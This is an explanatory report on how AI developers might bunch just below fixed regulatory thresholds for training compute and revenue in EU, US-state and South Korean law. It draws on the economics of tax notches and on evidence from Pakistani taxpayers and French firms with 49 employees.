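# Bunching and creative compliance just below fixed AI thresholds

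## What a fixed cutoff is and where AI rules use one

A bright-line threshold is a fixed cutoff, chosen in advance, that determines whether a legal or self-imposed duty applies. One example is the turnover at which a shop must register for VAT. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and South Korea have used such thresholds in AI regulation, so that a developer whose model or revenue exceeds a stated number takes on duties that a developer just below it does not have. Anyone close to a threshold has a reason to end up on the side with fewer duties. Economists call the pile-up of cases that can result bunching, and legal scholars use the term creative compliance for conduct that meets the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

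Suppose a developer plans to train a language model for the European market using 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips do on numbers with a decimal point, and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled, which is separate from the speed of the chips. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a systemic-risk model (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against adversarial use, assess and reduce risks at Union level, report serious incidents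 and secure the model against theft. A training run that ends at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent shorter, raises no such presumption, so the developer may have a reason to stop there.

A provider whose model crosses the line may argue in its notice that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the moment of crossing, and if the Commission agrees with the provider, they end on the day it tells the provider so. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, which brings the same duties. Crossing the line adds more duties for a developer that releases its models under a free and open-source licence, because it also loses exemptions from several documentation duties.

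The developer could train on less data and finish at 0.99 × 10^25. This is a real response, because the regulated activity itself changes. It could instead train the model as planned but leave a late round of fine-tuning out of the total by recording it as a separate research project (what belongs in the total is open to argument). This is a reporting response, because only the activity's measurement or label changes. Creative compliance could mean training two models at 0.6 × 10^25 each, one strong in science and code and the other in everything else, and selling them behind a single interface that sends each question to the better one. Neither model exceeds 10^25, but the customer gets something close to the product the rule was meant to catch. Evasion is breaking the rule and concealing it, for instance by training at 1.05 × 10^25, reporting 0.95 × 10^25 in the documentation and deleting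 the logs.

One act can fit two of these labels. The paired models are a real response, because the developer has changed what it trains, and also creative compliance, because it did so to defeat the rule. Other real responses are harmless or even welcome. If compute is a fair guide to risk, a developer that settles for a weaker model because the duties are heavy has reduced the risk that those duties address.

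### The cutoffs in AI law

President Biden set the first compute threshold on 30 October 2023, when his Executive Order 14110 put reporting duties on developers of models above 10^26 operations. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models using biological sequence data, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a critical primer from a company that builds language models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By then State Senator Scott Wiener had put 10^26 into a California bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed the bill in 2024 with an added cost test of $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) describes as centred on transparency and reporting.

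AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of that statute, contains the definition the other states have since adopted. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning one with broad training data and many possible uses, trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. New York adopted the same wording through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois followed with SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. South Korea also uses 10^26, along with other criteria, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea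 AI Basic Act*, a guide for American companies.

| Rule | Cutoff | What crossing triggers | Status in October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, indicator for general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, information for downstream developers, copyright policy, public summary of training content | Non-binding guideline; the duties themselves apply since 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
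| EU AI Act, systemic-risk presumption | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53, frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
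| California SB 53, large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two tests as California | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | Adopted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State Senate |
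| Illinois SB 315 | The same two tests as California | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay for a yearly independent audit | Adopted; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights | Risk identification, assessment and mitigation | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year | International Trade Administration |
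| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models using biological sequence data | Reporting duties | Revoked 20 January 2025 | Pistillo and colleagues; Cohere |

The two European numbers differ in legal weight. Legislators wrote 10^25 into the Act and required the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary. The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission reasons that 10^23 corresponds to the compute typically needed to train a model with one billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. A model above 10^23 can still fail to count as general-purpose if it lacks generality,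 and a versatile model below it can count, so a developer gains little certainty by stopping at 0.99 × 10^23.

In the three American states, passing the compute threshold alone triggers only the lighter duties. The heavier ones apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A company with revenue of $300 million that trains a model at 2 × 10^26 must therefore publish a transparency report and report any critical safety incident to the state, but it doesn't need a safety framework. In New York, the main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply only to large frontier developers. In California and New York, a person counts as a frontier developer on starting a run that is *intended* to pass 10^26, so a company that wants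 to avoid that status has to plan a smaller run before it starts training.

New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 originally defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million, according to an article on JD Supra. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative record on LegiPlex (2026). It replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their former level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new definition of a frontier model has no clause on distillation,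 so the law no longer explicitly guards against developers using it to get a large model's abilities while staying under a compute threshold. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three state laws nearly identical in definitions, requirements and enforcement. A developer that keeps a model's training compute below 10^26 operations can therefore avoid the frontier-model definition in all three states.

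Some AI cutoffs are based on revenue or users. A foreign company without an office in South Korea may have to appoint a domestic representative if its total revenue in the previous year reached 1 trillion won (about $662 million), if its revenue from AI services reached 10 billion won, or if it averaged a million daily users in the country over three months.

### Why legislators chose compute

A fixed cutoff needs a quantity that the developer knows before release and that others can check. Pistillo and colleagues argue for training compute because more of it has been associated with better performance, no model can be trained without it, and a developer can estimate it before training and a third party can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, because the compute for a leading model costs millions of dollars. California's SB 53 includes similar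 criteria. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year from 2027, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

The main criticism in 2024 was that compute is a poor proxy for risk. Cohere, drawing on an essay by Sara Hooker, who headed its research arm, argued that thresholds work in fields such as neonatal medicine, where low birth weight has a well-evidenced link to harm, but that AI has no such link. Cleaner data, better fine-tuning and new architectures improve a model's ability without a matching rise in training compute, and a model's danger also depends on where and how people use it. Cohere added that developers might game the threshold instead of dealing with risks, although it had no case to cite. It also gave examples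 of small models beating large ones, such as the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 against the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. These examples compare newer models with older ones and measure size in parameters, although a developer can also raise training compute by training a small model on more data. They show only that a given level of ability takes fewer resources each year, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Pistillo and colleagues accept this, and want compute to serve as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating the number.

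### Cutoffs that developers write for themselves

An evaluation trigger is a test result that requires a developer to add safeguards, test further or hold a model back. A company might commit to restricting access to any model that solves half the tasks in a set of hacking exercises. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, companies promised to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess the capability thresholds that mark a possible catastrophic risk, and how they apply mitigations based on those assessments.

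A developer cannot move the 10^25 line and can stay below it only by changing the model or the compute count. With an evaluation trigger, the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. It chooses the tasks, decides how hard to try to elicit the model's best performance, and judges whether a score just under the threshold is close enough to act on. State law constrains these choices mostly through public disclosure. A large frontier developer may not make materially false statements about its compliance, and in New York it risks a penalty if it departs from its own framework. In Illinois, an independent auditor will check compliance every year from 2028. None of the three statutes sets the score that should count as dangerous, and a developer that raises its own threshold may publish the change, with a justification, up to thirty days after making it.

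## Economic theory: why a cutoff makes some developers stop just short

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP gives a developer that planned a run of 1.05 × 10^25 a reason to stop at 0.99 × 10^25. A developer that planned 1.5 or 10 times the threshold would give up much more of its model's ability by stopping below it, so its choice is less obvious. The choice depends on how the loss from a smaller run compares with the cost of complying with the duties. Public economists built a model of this kind of choice for income tax, and it applies to training runs with few changes.

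### Kinks and notches

A tax schedule can change at a cutoff in two ways. Suppose people pay 10 per cent on incomes up to 100,000 rupees. If they pay 12.5 per cent only on the part above 100,000, the tax on the next rupee rises from 0.10 to 0.125 rupees, but the total bill doesn't jump. Economists call this a kink. If earning more than 100,000 puts the *whole* income on the 12.5 per cent rate, the bill jumps by 2,500 rupees at the cutoff, which is called a notch. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, a review of the field, describes a kink as a break in the slope of the choices open to a person and a notch as a break in their level.

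The 10^25 threshold creates a notch because all the duties begin there. A provider at 1.01 × 10^25 owes the same duties as one at 5 × 10^25.

People who earn just past a notch can take home less than people who earn slightly less. In the example, someone who earns 101,000 rupees takes home 88,375, while someone who earns 100,000 takes home 90,000. Take-home pay recovers to 90,000 only at an income of about 102,857. Nobody gains by earning an amount in between, because they could work less and take home more by earning 100,000. Economists call this range the dominated region.

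### The notch model

In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) studied Pakistan's income tax, which applied each bracket's rate to a person's whole income. Tax therefore jumped at each cutoff, creating a "notch". People in their model differ in earning ability, and each weighs take-home pay against effort. Without a notch, their incomes spread out smoothly. With one, people who would have earned less than the cutoff change nothing. Those who would have earned a little more cut their income to the cutoff. Those who would have earned much more stay above it, because the income they would give up is worth more to them than the tax they would save. The full derivation also appears as a chapter of Waseem's thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*.

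The marginal buncher is the person with the highest original income who still moves down to the cutoff, and is indifferent between stopping there and choosing the best income above it. Everyone whose income would have been between the cutoff and the marginal buncher's original income bunches at the cutoff, so the number of bunchers is roughly the width of this interval multiplied by the number of people who would have been at each income within it. Unlike a kink, a notch moves even people whose earnings do not respond to tax rates, because they too gain by leaving the dominated region.

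The pile below the line corresponds to a missing mass above it, made up of cases that would have been there without the notch. If everyone responded alike, the interval just above the line would be empty. Because some people respond more than others, the missing mass is greatest just past the line and shrinks further up. If the number of people was already falling steeply with income, the distribution may show no visible hole.

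Many people also fail to respond because they do not know about the notch or find it hard to adjust. Kleven and Waseem measure this using the dominated region, where no one who knew about the notch and could easily adjust would choose to be. About 90 per cent of the Pakistani wage earners in that region stayed there, so the amount of bunching at a cutoff can greatly understate the incentive behind it. AI developers are few and employ lawyers, so they are probably more likely than wage earners to know about a cutoff, but a training run is hard to resize once the contracts for chips are signed.

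### A worked example for training compute

Suppose a developer values a model trained on C FLOP at A·ln(C), where ln is the natural logarithm and A is a dollar amount that differs between developers. Each doubling of compute then adds the same value. Compute costs p dollars per FLOP, so the developer's net gain is A·ln(C) − p·C. One more FLOP adds A/C in value and costs p, so without a rule the developer would choose C0 = A/p, where the two are equal.

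Now let C* be the line and let r be the ratio C0/C*, so that r = 2 describes a developer that wants twice the line. By stopping at the line, the developer loses A·ln(r) in value and saves p·(C0 − C*) in compute. Since A equals r·p·C*, the net loss is:

p·C*·(r ln r − r + 1)

The developer stops if this loss is smaller than the cost of crossing. Suppose a run at the line costs $30 million and crossing costs $5 million in staff, testing, security work and delay. The logarithm and the dollar figures are assumptions chosen to show how the parts of the problem fit together, not estimates of any real developer's costs.

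A developer that planned to train at 1.05 times the line would lose about $1.54 million in value by stopping at the line and save $1.5 million in compute. Its net loss of about $37,000 is far less than the $5 million cost of crossing, so it stops. A developer that wants 1.63 times the line would lose about $23.9 million in value and save $18.9 million. This developer is the marginal buncher, because its net loss of $5 million equals the cost of crossing. Developers that want more than 1.63 times the line cross it and train at the scale they originally wanted, because a lump-sum cost does not change the value of the next FLOP. The model predicts a pile of developers at the line and an empty gap between the line and 1.63 times the line. If crossing costs only $1 million, the gap ends at about 1.27 times the line.

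By the same arithmetic, a kink has a much weaker effect. If the rule added 10 per cent to the price of each FLOP beyond the line, only developers that wanted up to 1.10 times the line would stop at it. If crossing the line added 10 per cent to the price of the whole run, developers that wanted up to about 1.60 times the line would stop. A surcharge on only the extra compute would have to reach 63 per cent to stop as many developers as the $5 million lump sum does.

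The range depends on the assumptions as follows. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as in the first row.

| Assumption | Developers stop if they want up to | Loss from stopping for a developer that wants ten times the line |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic value, $30 million run at the line, $5 million to cross | 1.63 times the line | $420 million |
| Crossing costs $1 million | 1.27 | $420 million |
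| Regulator imposes the duties anyway on half of those that stop | 1.44 | $420 million |
| Value grows with the square root of compute | 1.98 | $140 million |
| Value approaches a ceiling (the shortfall halves with each doubling) | 1.41 | $2.4 billion |
| Run at the line costs $300 million | 1.19 | $4.2 billion |
| Run at the line costs $3 million | 3.32 | $42 million |

How far above the line a developer's preferred run can be before it stops being worthwhile to stay just below depends on the ratio of the crossing cost to the training cost. When the ratio is small, this distance grows roughly with its square root, so quadrupling the cost of the duties about doubles the distance. At a constant price of compute, a run at the American line of 10^26 costs ten times as much as one at the European line of 10^25. Equally costly duties would therefore hold back developers who would otherwise train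 at up to 1.19 times the American line, against 1.63 times the European one. If the price of compute fell tenfold while the duties cost the same, the European figure would rise to 3.32, although the lower price would also make every developer want to train at a larger scale.

The shape of the value curve affects the width of the band less than it might seem. If returns to compute fade quickly, a developer that still wants 1.5 times the line must value the first extra FLOP highly, so it loses more by stopping short and the band narrows. If returns fade slowly, the band widens to reach almost twice the line.

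The dominated region carries over only loosely to training runs. In the tax case it is the same for everyone, because earnings and tax are both in rupees. With training runs, it depends on how much each developer values compute. For a developer that wants twice the line, every scale from the line up to about 1.20 times the line is worse than stopping just short. For one that wants three times the line, the region ends at about 1.09. A model at 1.05 times the line is therefore not proof that its developer made a mistake, because a developer that values compute very highly but has run out of chips could sensibly end up there.

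### Who has a reason to stop

In every row of the table, a developer that wants to use ten times the threshold compute would lose much more by stopping just below the threshold than by complying with the duties. In the first row, the loss is 84 times the cost of the duties. Only developers whose planned training runs are already close to the threshold have a reason to stop short, and the largest laboratories are not among them. If the most capable models also carry the most risk, a compute threshold still covers the models it matters most to regulate, even if some smaller developers reduce their training runs to avoid it.

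This assumes that the cost of crossing is modest and does not grow with the developer's size. A developer that wants ten times the line would stop at it only if crossing cost $420 million or more. Paperwork and testing are unlikely to cost that much, but a duty that delayed a flagship release by several months might.

The model also suggests that the pile may be small in absolute terms. Suppose developers release 20 models a year in each tenfold range of compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The range from the line to 1.63 times the line then contains about four models. Even if the developers of all four stopped short, there would be only four extra models just under the line, which an observer could easily mistake for chance, especially given the error in estimates of training compute.

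### Growth past a fixed line

Developers' plans grow, but the threshold stays fixed until a legislature or regulator moves it. If a developer wants 1.2 times the threshold this year, stops just below it, and its plans grow by 20 per cent a year, it will want 1.44 times the threshold next year and stop again. The year after, it will want about 1.73 times the threshold and cross. If its plans double every year instead, it will want 2.4 times the threshold next year and cross then, because stopping would cost it about $21 million. At that rate of growth, a developer spends less than nine months in the range where stopping is worthwhile. Other developers enter the range as their plans grow, so the group just below the threshold can persist for years while its members change.

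Growth matters even more if firms pay much of the cost of crossing only once. Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-dependent regulations*, asked why any French firm has exactly 50 employees, the number at which many labour rules begin. They argue that much of the cost lies in learning the rules and adapting to them. A firm hesitates the first time it reaches the limit, but once it has paid that cost, the limit no longer matters to it. AI duties probably have both one-off and recurring costs. A developer sets up a safety framework and a testing team once, but it must evaluate each new model.

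Suppose $4 million of the $5 million is a one-off cost. A developer that has already crossed the line faces only the remaining $1 million on its next model, so it stops short only if the model it would otherwise build is at most 1.27 times the line. For a developer that has never crossed but expects to do so next year, postponing the $4 million for a year saves about $360,000 at an interest rate of 10 per cent. Together with the $1 million, that gives it a reason to stop short only if the model it would otherwise build is at most about 1.32 times the line. The full range, up to 1.63 times the line, applies to developers that do not expect to cross in later years, such as a company that serves a niche market with models of about the same size each year.

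A gain in experience has a similar effect. Waseem notes that if earning more today raises a person's future wages, the dominated region shrinks but doesn't disappear, because just above the cutoff the future gain is too small to offset the tax jump. Similarly, a developer has more reason to cross a threshold if it learns from a larger run how to train the next one, but it learns little more from a run at 1.05 times the threshold than from one at 0.99 times.

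Growth does not always solve the problem. The worked example assumes that the developer chooses its scale afresh each year, so stopping short one year does not affect the next. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026) drop that assumption in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*. A firm that holds back to stay under a threshold starts the next year from a smaller base, and the shortfall accumulates. Their simplest model has only small and large firms. If one in ten small firms becomes large each year and one in ten large firms becomes small, half of all firms end up large. If a threshold deters 30 per cent of the small firms that would have grown, the long-run share of large firms falls to about 41 per cent. In the fuller model, there are fewer firms far above the threshold as well as just past it. They estimate that a Finnish payroll tax notch left 18 per cent fewer firms above it.

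Whether AI developers resemble these firms depends on what determines how much compute they want. If it is investors' money and falling chip prices, training one smaller model will have little lasting effect. If revenue from this year's model pays for next year's, a developer that stops short of the threshold may fall behind permanently. Jysmä and colleagues also leave out firms entering and leaving the market, which may matter more in an industry as young as AI.

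### When it is cheaper to count differently

A developer can also avoid the duties by changing what it reports, which lets it keep some or all of the compute it would otherwise give up. Suppose it can plausibly record a fifth of its run as separate research, at no cost. It can then train at 1.25 times the line and report a total equal to the line. Developers that want up to 1.25 times the line avoid the duties without reducing their compute. Those that want more have to cut their runs to 1.25 times the line, and this is worthwhile for any developer that wants up to about 1.95 times the line, compared with 1.63 times when the only option was to train less.

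Whether the largest laboratories cross the line openly depends on the cost of relabelling. If hiding a larger excess costs more, because it takes bolder accounting and carries a greater risk of discovery, developers far above the line will still cross openly. But if a developer could split any run on paper for a flat $1 million, every developer above the line would save $4 million by doing so, even one at ten times the line. A vague counting rule can therefore undo the notch model's main reassurance, which is that developers far above the line have no reason to hide it. Leaving less room for such accounting may do more to protect a threshold than cutting the cost of the duties.

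A pile at a cutoff can come from real changes in behavior or from misreporting. Economists separate the two by looking for cases where one can be ruled out. Waseem studied a minimum tax on Pakistani companies, where passing the cutoff barely changed the reward for producing more but greatly changed the reward for overstating costs. Real changes in output could not plausibly explain a large pile there, so he attributed it mostly to evasion. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, an earlier draft of their paper, compared the incomes wage earners declared with the wages employers reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. For AI, the equivalent would be to compare a developer's own compute total with the records of the cloud company that ran the chips.

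### When an exemption is worth the distortion

Every threshold exempts those below it, and the usual economic argument for such exemptions starts with fixed costs. Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, points out that the cost of complying with a regulation does not shrink in proportion to the size of the firm, while the regulation's benefits generally do. In his mathematical model this supports exempting small businesses whatever assumptions he makes, but he finds the case more ambiguous once he considers real-world issues such as transaction costs and the cumulative effect of many regulations. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, also find that lighter rules for smaller firms can raise the net benefit of regulation, but that they can discourage firms from growing past the limit.

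Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, gave an early formal treatment of the subject. In their model, a regulator taxes firms to reduce the harm they cause to others, and collecting the tax imposes administrative costs on both the firm and the agency. Firms differ in a scarce factor, which they take to be managerial ability. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, objects that the government in this model can observe each firm's type, so it could tell a naturally small firm from one that had shrunk to escape the rule. Real regulators usually cannot. Regulators enforcing a compute threshold have the same problem, since nobody outside a company knows how large a training run it would have preferred without the threshold.

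Kaplow's model assumes that the regulator observes only how much each firm produces. Each unit causes harm, which regulation reduces but does not eliminate. Regulated firms pay a fixed compliance cost plus an extra cost per unit. Firms that produce no more than a set limit are exempt. The most efficient firms exceed the limit and accept regulation, the least efficient would produce less than the limit anyway, and those in between produce exactly the limit.

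Kaplow shows that this clustering can be beneficial, although economists usually treat it as a drawback of exemptions. A firm that cuts its output to the limit causes more harm per unit because it escapes regulation, but it also produces fewer units, so total harm can go up or down. If a firm is indifferent between cutting output and staying above the limit, the compliance cost it saves equals the profit it forgoes, so only the change in harm determines whether the cut is beneficial.

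In the worked example, that firm is the developer that wants 1.63 times the line. If harm is proportional to compute, stopping at the line removes about 39 per cent of the harm that its model would cause without safeguards. Society is better off only if the duties would have removed less than that. The developer that wants 1.05 times the line cuts its compute by only about 5 per cent, so nearly all the risk remains and the safeguards are gone. But society also saves almost $5 million in compliance costs, so stopping short does damage only if the safeguards on that model would have been worth more than that.

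Kaplow also finds that higher compliance costs do not necessarily call for a higher exemption, because raising the limit affects social welfare in two ways, and either effect can be positive or negative. Some regulated firms drop down to the new limit, which can raise or lower total harm. Firms already clustered at the old limit expand, which adds both harm and profit, and either can be larger. The best exemption can be zero even when compliance is expensive, if unregulated output is harmful enough. A rule can also be worth having even if no firm ever complies with it, because the most efficient firms all hold their output at the limit and so cause less harm. In the same way, a compute threshold with duties so heavy that no developer crossed it would cap the size of training runs.

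His model assumes that each unit of output does the same harm within the regulated group and within the exempt group, which may not hold for AI. If the danger of a model rises steeply with compute, models below the line do little harm and a generous exemption adds little risk. If, as Cohere argued, small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the exemption leaves out much of the risk, and developers who trim their models to qualify add to that risk. The case for a high threshold depends more on how danger varies with compute than on how many developers stop short.

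Kaplow also describes a system with no incentive to cluster. The government would tax every unit of output at a rate equal to the harm it causes, with one rate for regulated firms and another for exempt ones. Each firm could then choose whether to be regulated, and its choice would be the best one for society. But the government would need to know the harm per unit in both groups, and nobody has reliable figures for AI models.

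## Statistical evidence from taxes, firm size and banking

If crossing a cutoff triggers a lump-sum cost, unusually many cases should fall just below it and unusually few just above. Economists have looked for this pattern in tax returns, payroll records and company accounts, where a single cutoff can affect hundreds of thousands of people or firms. They use a method called the bunching estimator, which compares the number of cases near a cutoff with the number that would probably have been there without it.

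### How the bunching estimator works

A researcher sorts the cases into narrow bins, such as firms with 47 employees and firms with 48, and counts the cases in each. The researcher then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins around the cutoff because the rule may have changed their counts. The curve's values in the omitted bins are the counterfactual, an estimate of what the counts would have been without the rule. The difference between the actual and counterfactual counts measures the response to the rule.

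The table uses invented numbers for a rule that starts at 50 employees.

| Employees | Firms counted | Counterfactual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 106 | 106 | 0 |
| 48 | 114 | 104 | +10 |
| 49 | 192 | 102 | +90 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| 51 | 68 | 98 | −30 |
| 52 | 82 | 96 | −14 |
| 53 | 88 | 94 | −6 |
| 54 | 92 | 92 | 0 |

The pile at 48 and 49 employees contains 100 extra firms, and 100 firms are missing from 50 to 53. Without the rule, about 100 firms would have had 50 employees, so the pile is as large as if all of them had stopped at 49. But 50 firms still have 50 employees. If that size lies in the dominated region, friction kept them there, which is the economists' term for ignorance of a rule or difficulty in adjusting to it. In that case, friction held back half of the firms, and the pile would have been about twice as large without it.

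Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, give the equation for the curve:

c_j = β0 + β1·d_j + β2·d_j^2 + … + βp·d_j^p + γ_j + ν_j

Here c_j is the number of firms in bin j, and d_j is the value that defines the bin, in their study research spending as a share of sales. The β terms describe the smooth curve. γ_j is a separate correction for each omitted bin and is zero everywhere else, so the omitted bins don't influence the curve. ν_j is leftover noise. The researcher must decide how flexible to make the curve and where the omitted range starts and ends. Chen and colleagues use the data to make both choices, requiring that the number of extra firms on one side of the cutoff equal the number missing on the other. The method assumes that no firm outside the omitted range responds to the rule.

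### Taxpayers in the United States and Pakistan

Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, used the size of such piles to estimate how strongly Americans respond to taxes. He looked at tax returns around kinks, the income levels where the tax rate on the next dollar changes. The Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the earnings of low-paid workers, grows with each extra dollar earned until it reaches its maximum at its first kink. Saez found a clear pile there, but only among the self-employed. He also found one at the income where people start to owe tax, and none at any other kink.

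Employers report their workers' wages to the tax office, while the self-employed largely report their own income. That may explain why only the self-employed bunched, and Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the pattern. In an earlier version of the study, he found more bunching among people who itemized their deductions, and so had more items to adjust, than among those who did not.

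Notches give people a stronger reason to move than kinks do. Kleven and Waseem studied notches in Pakistan, using the records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return there from 2006 to 2008. Wage earners and the self-employed had separate tax schedules, both with notches. Among the self-employed, Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching below every notch and missing mass above it. Wage earners showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

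Friction explains most of the difference between the two groups. About 90 per cent of the wage earners in the dominated region stayed there, compared with 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed. Dividing each pile by the share of people who responded gives its size without friction, which is about ten times the observed pile for wage earners and two to five times for the self-employed.

Even after this correction, people were fairly unresponsive. Kleven and Waseem estimated an elasticity of about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and less for wage earners. This is the percentage by which earnings rise when the share of the next rupee that a person keeps rises by 1 per cent. Notches still produced large piles because crossing one by a single rupee costs so much, so a large pile does not show that people are especially sensitive to a rule.

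The people who stayed in the dominated region were more likely to be new to filing tax returns, to have made the same mistake before and to score low on measures of financial sophistication. Bunching may therefore grow as people become familiar with a rule.

In 2008, Pakistan gave wage earners a second tax schedule, with kinks instead of notches, and let each person use whichever produced the lower tax. The piles and the missing mass at the old notches disappeared, and the new kinks produced at most small piles that could have been due to chance. Since the income levels at the old notches had not changed, a liking for particular round figures cannot explain the earlier piles.

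Pakistani law also created a notch based on the type of income people earned. Anyone who got more than half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all their income. Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just below the 50 per cent mark and fewer than expected just above it. Those just below had shifted income from one category to the other, which lowered their tax without necessarily lowering their total income.

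### French firms with 49 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees must create a works council (a body that represents staff) and a health and safety committee, and send the Labour Ministry detailed information on all their workers, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a dip just above. American firms show no such bulge at that size.

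The study used a power law as its counterfactual instead of a flexible curve. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so a graph of the number of firms against their size is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In France, the line breaks at 50 employees and resumes at a lower level further up. This drop suggests that the duties raise the cost of every worker, because a lump-sum cost would not make firms far above the cutoff smaller. It is also a problem for the standard estimator, since a curve fitted to those larger firms would already include part of the rule's effect.

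Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. In their model, the duties reduce demand for workers, which lowers wages. Workers bear most of the cost, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages and are exempt from the duties.

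This evidence depends on firm size, which researchers usually took from the firm's own tax return. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, checked these figures against payroll declarations. French employers must declare each worker's hours and employment dates to the social security system and risk heavy fines for errors. The researchers used these declarations to recalculate each firm's headcount under the tax form's definition. The spike at 49 employees disappeared, and the number of firms fell smoothly as headcount rose past 50.

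They also compared the two headcounts firm by firm from 2002 to 2015 and found that only 10 to 20 per cent of firms declared exactly the recalculated number. Even among firms whose true size was below 50, about half declared too few employees, so some errors had nothing to do with the duties. But the share that under-reported jumped from about 50 to about 70 per cent at the cutoff. Under-reporting by one employee was also most common among firms with 50, by two among firms with 51, and so on. Each of these errors puts the declared number at 49, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

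Under-reporting worked because in practice the duties followed the declared number. About 25 per cent of firms that declared 49 employees had a works council the following year or had tried to elect one, compared with about 60 per cent of firms that declared just over 50. When the researchers sorted firms by an estimate of the headcount that the law actually uses, they found almost no jump in this share at 50. Profit-sharing payments followed the same pattern. Among firms that declared exactly 50, the share with a works council was in between, and the researchers suggest that some managers and employees wrongly believed the duties started at 51.

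The legal headcount was hard to calculate and not public. A firm had to work out its full-time equivalent staff every month and came under the duties only after exceeding the cutoff for 12 months in three years. The headcount on the tax form had no effect on the firm's tax, so tax inspectors had little reason to check it. Yet the tax-form headcount was usually the only public figure, so a trade union looking for firms that should have a works council had to rely on it.

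These results weaken the estimates of the economic cost. If the firms at 49 had held back their growth, payroll records would also show a cluster of firms there. Garicano and colleagues allowed for random measurement error and say their results hold up when they consider ways to evade the rules. But deliberate under-reporting can create a cluster rather than blur one, as random error would. Askenazy and colleagues also found no sign that under-reporting firms grew more slowly than similar firms that reported 50 or more. The under-reporting firms were less likely to have crossed the cutoff before, which fits the idea that much of the cost comes from adapting to the rules the first time.

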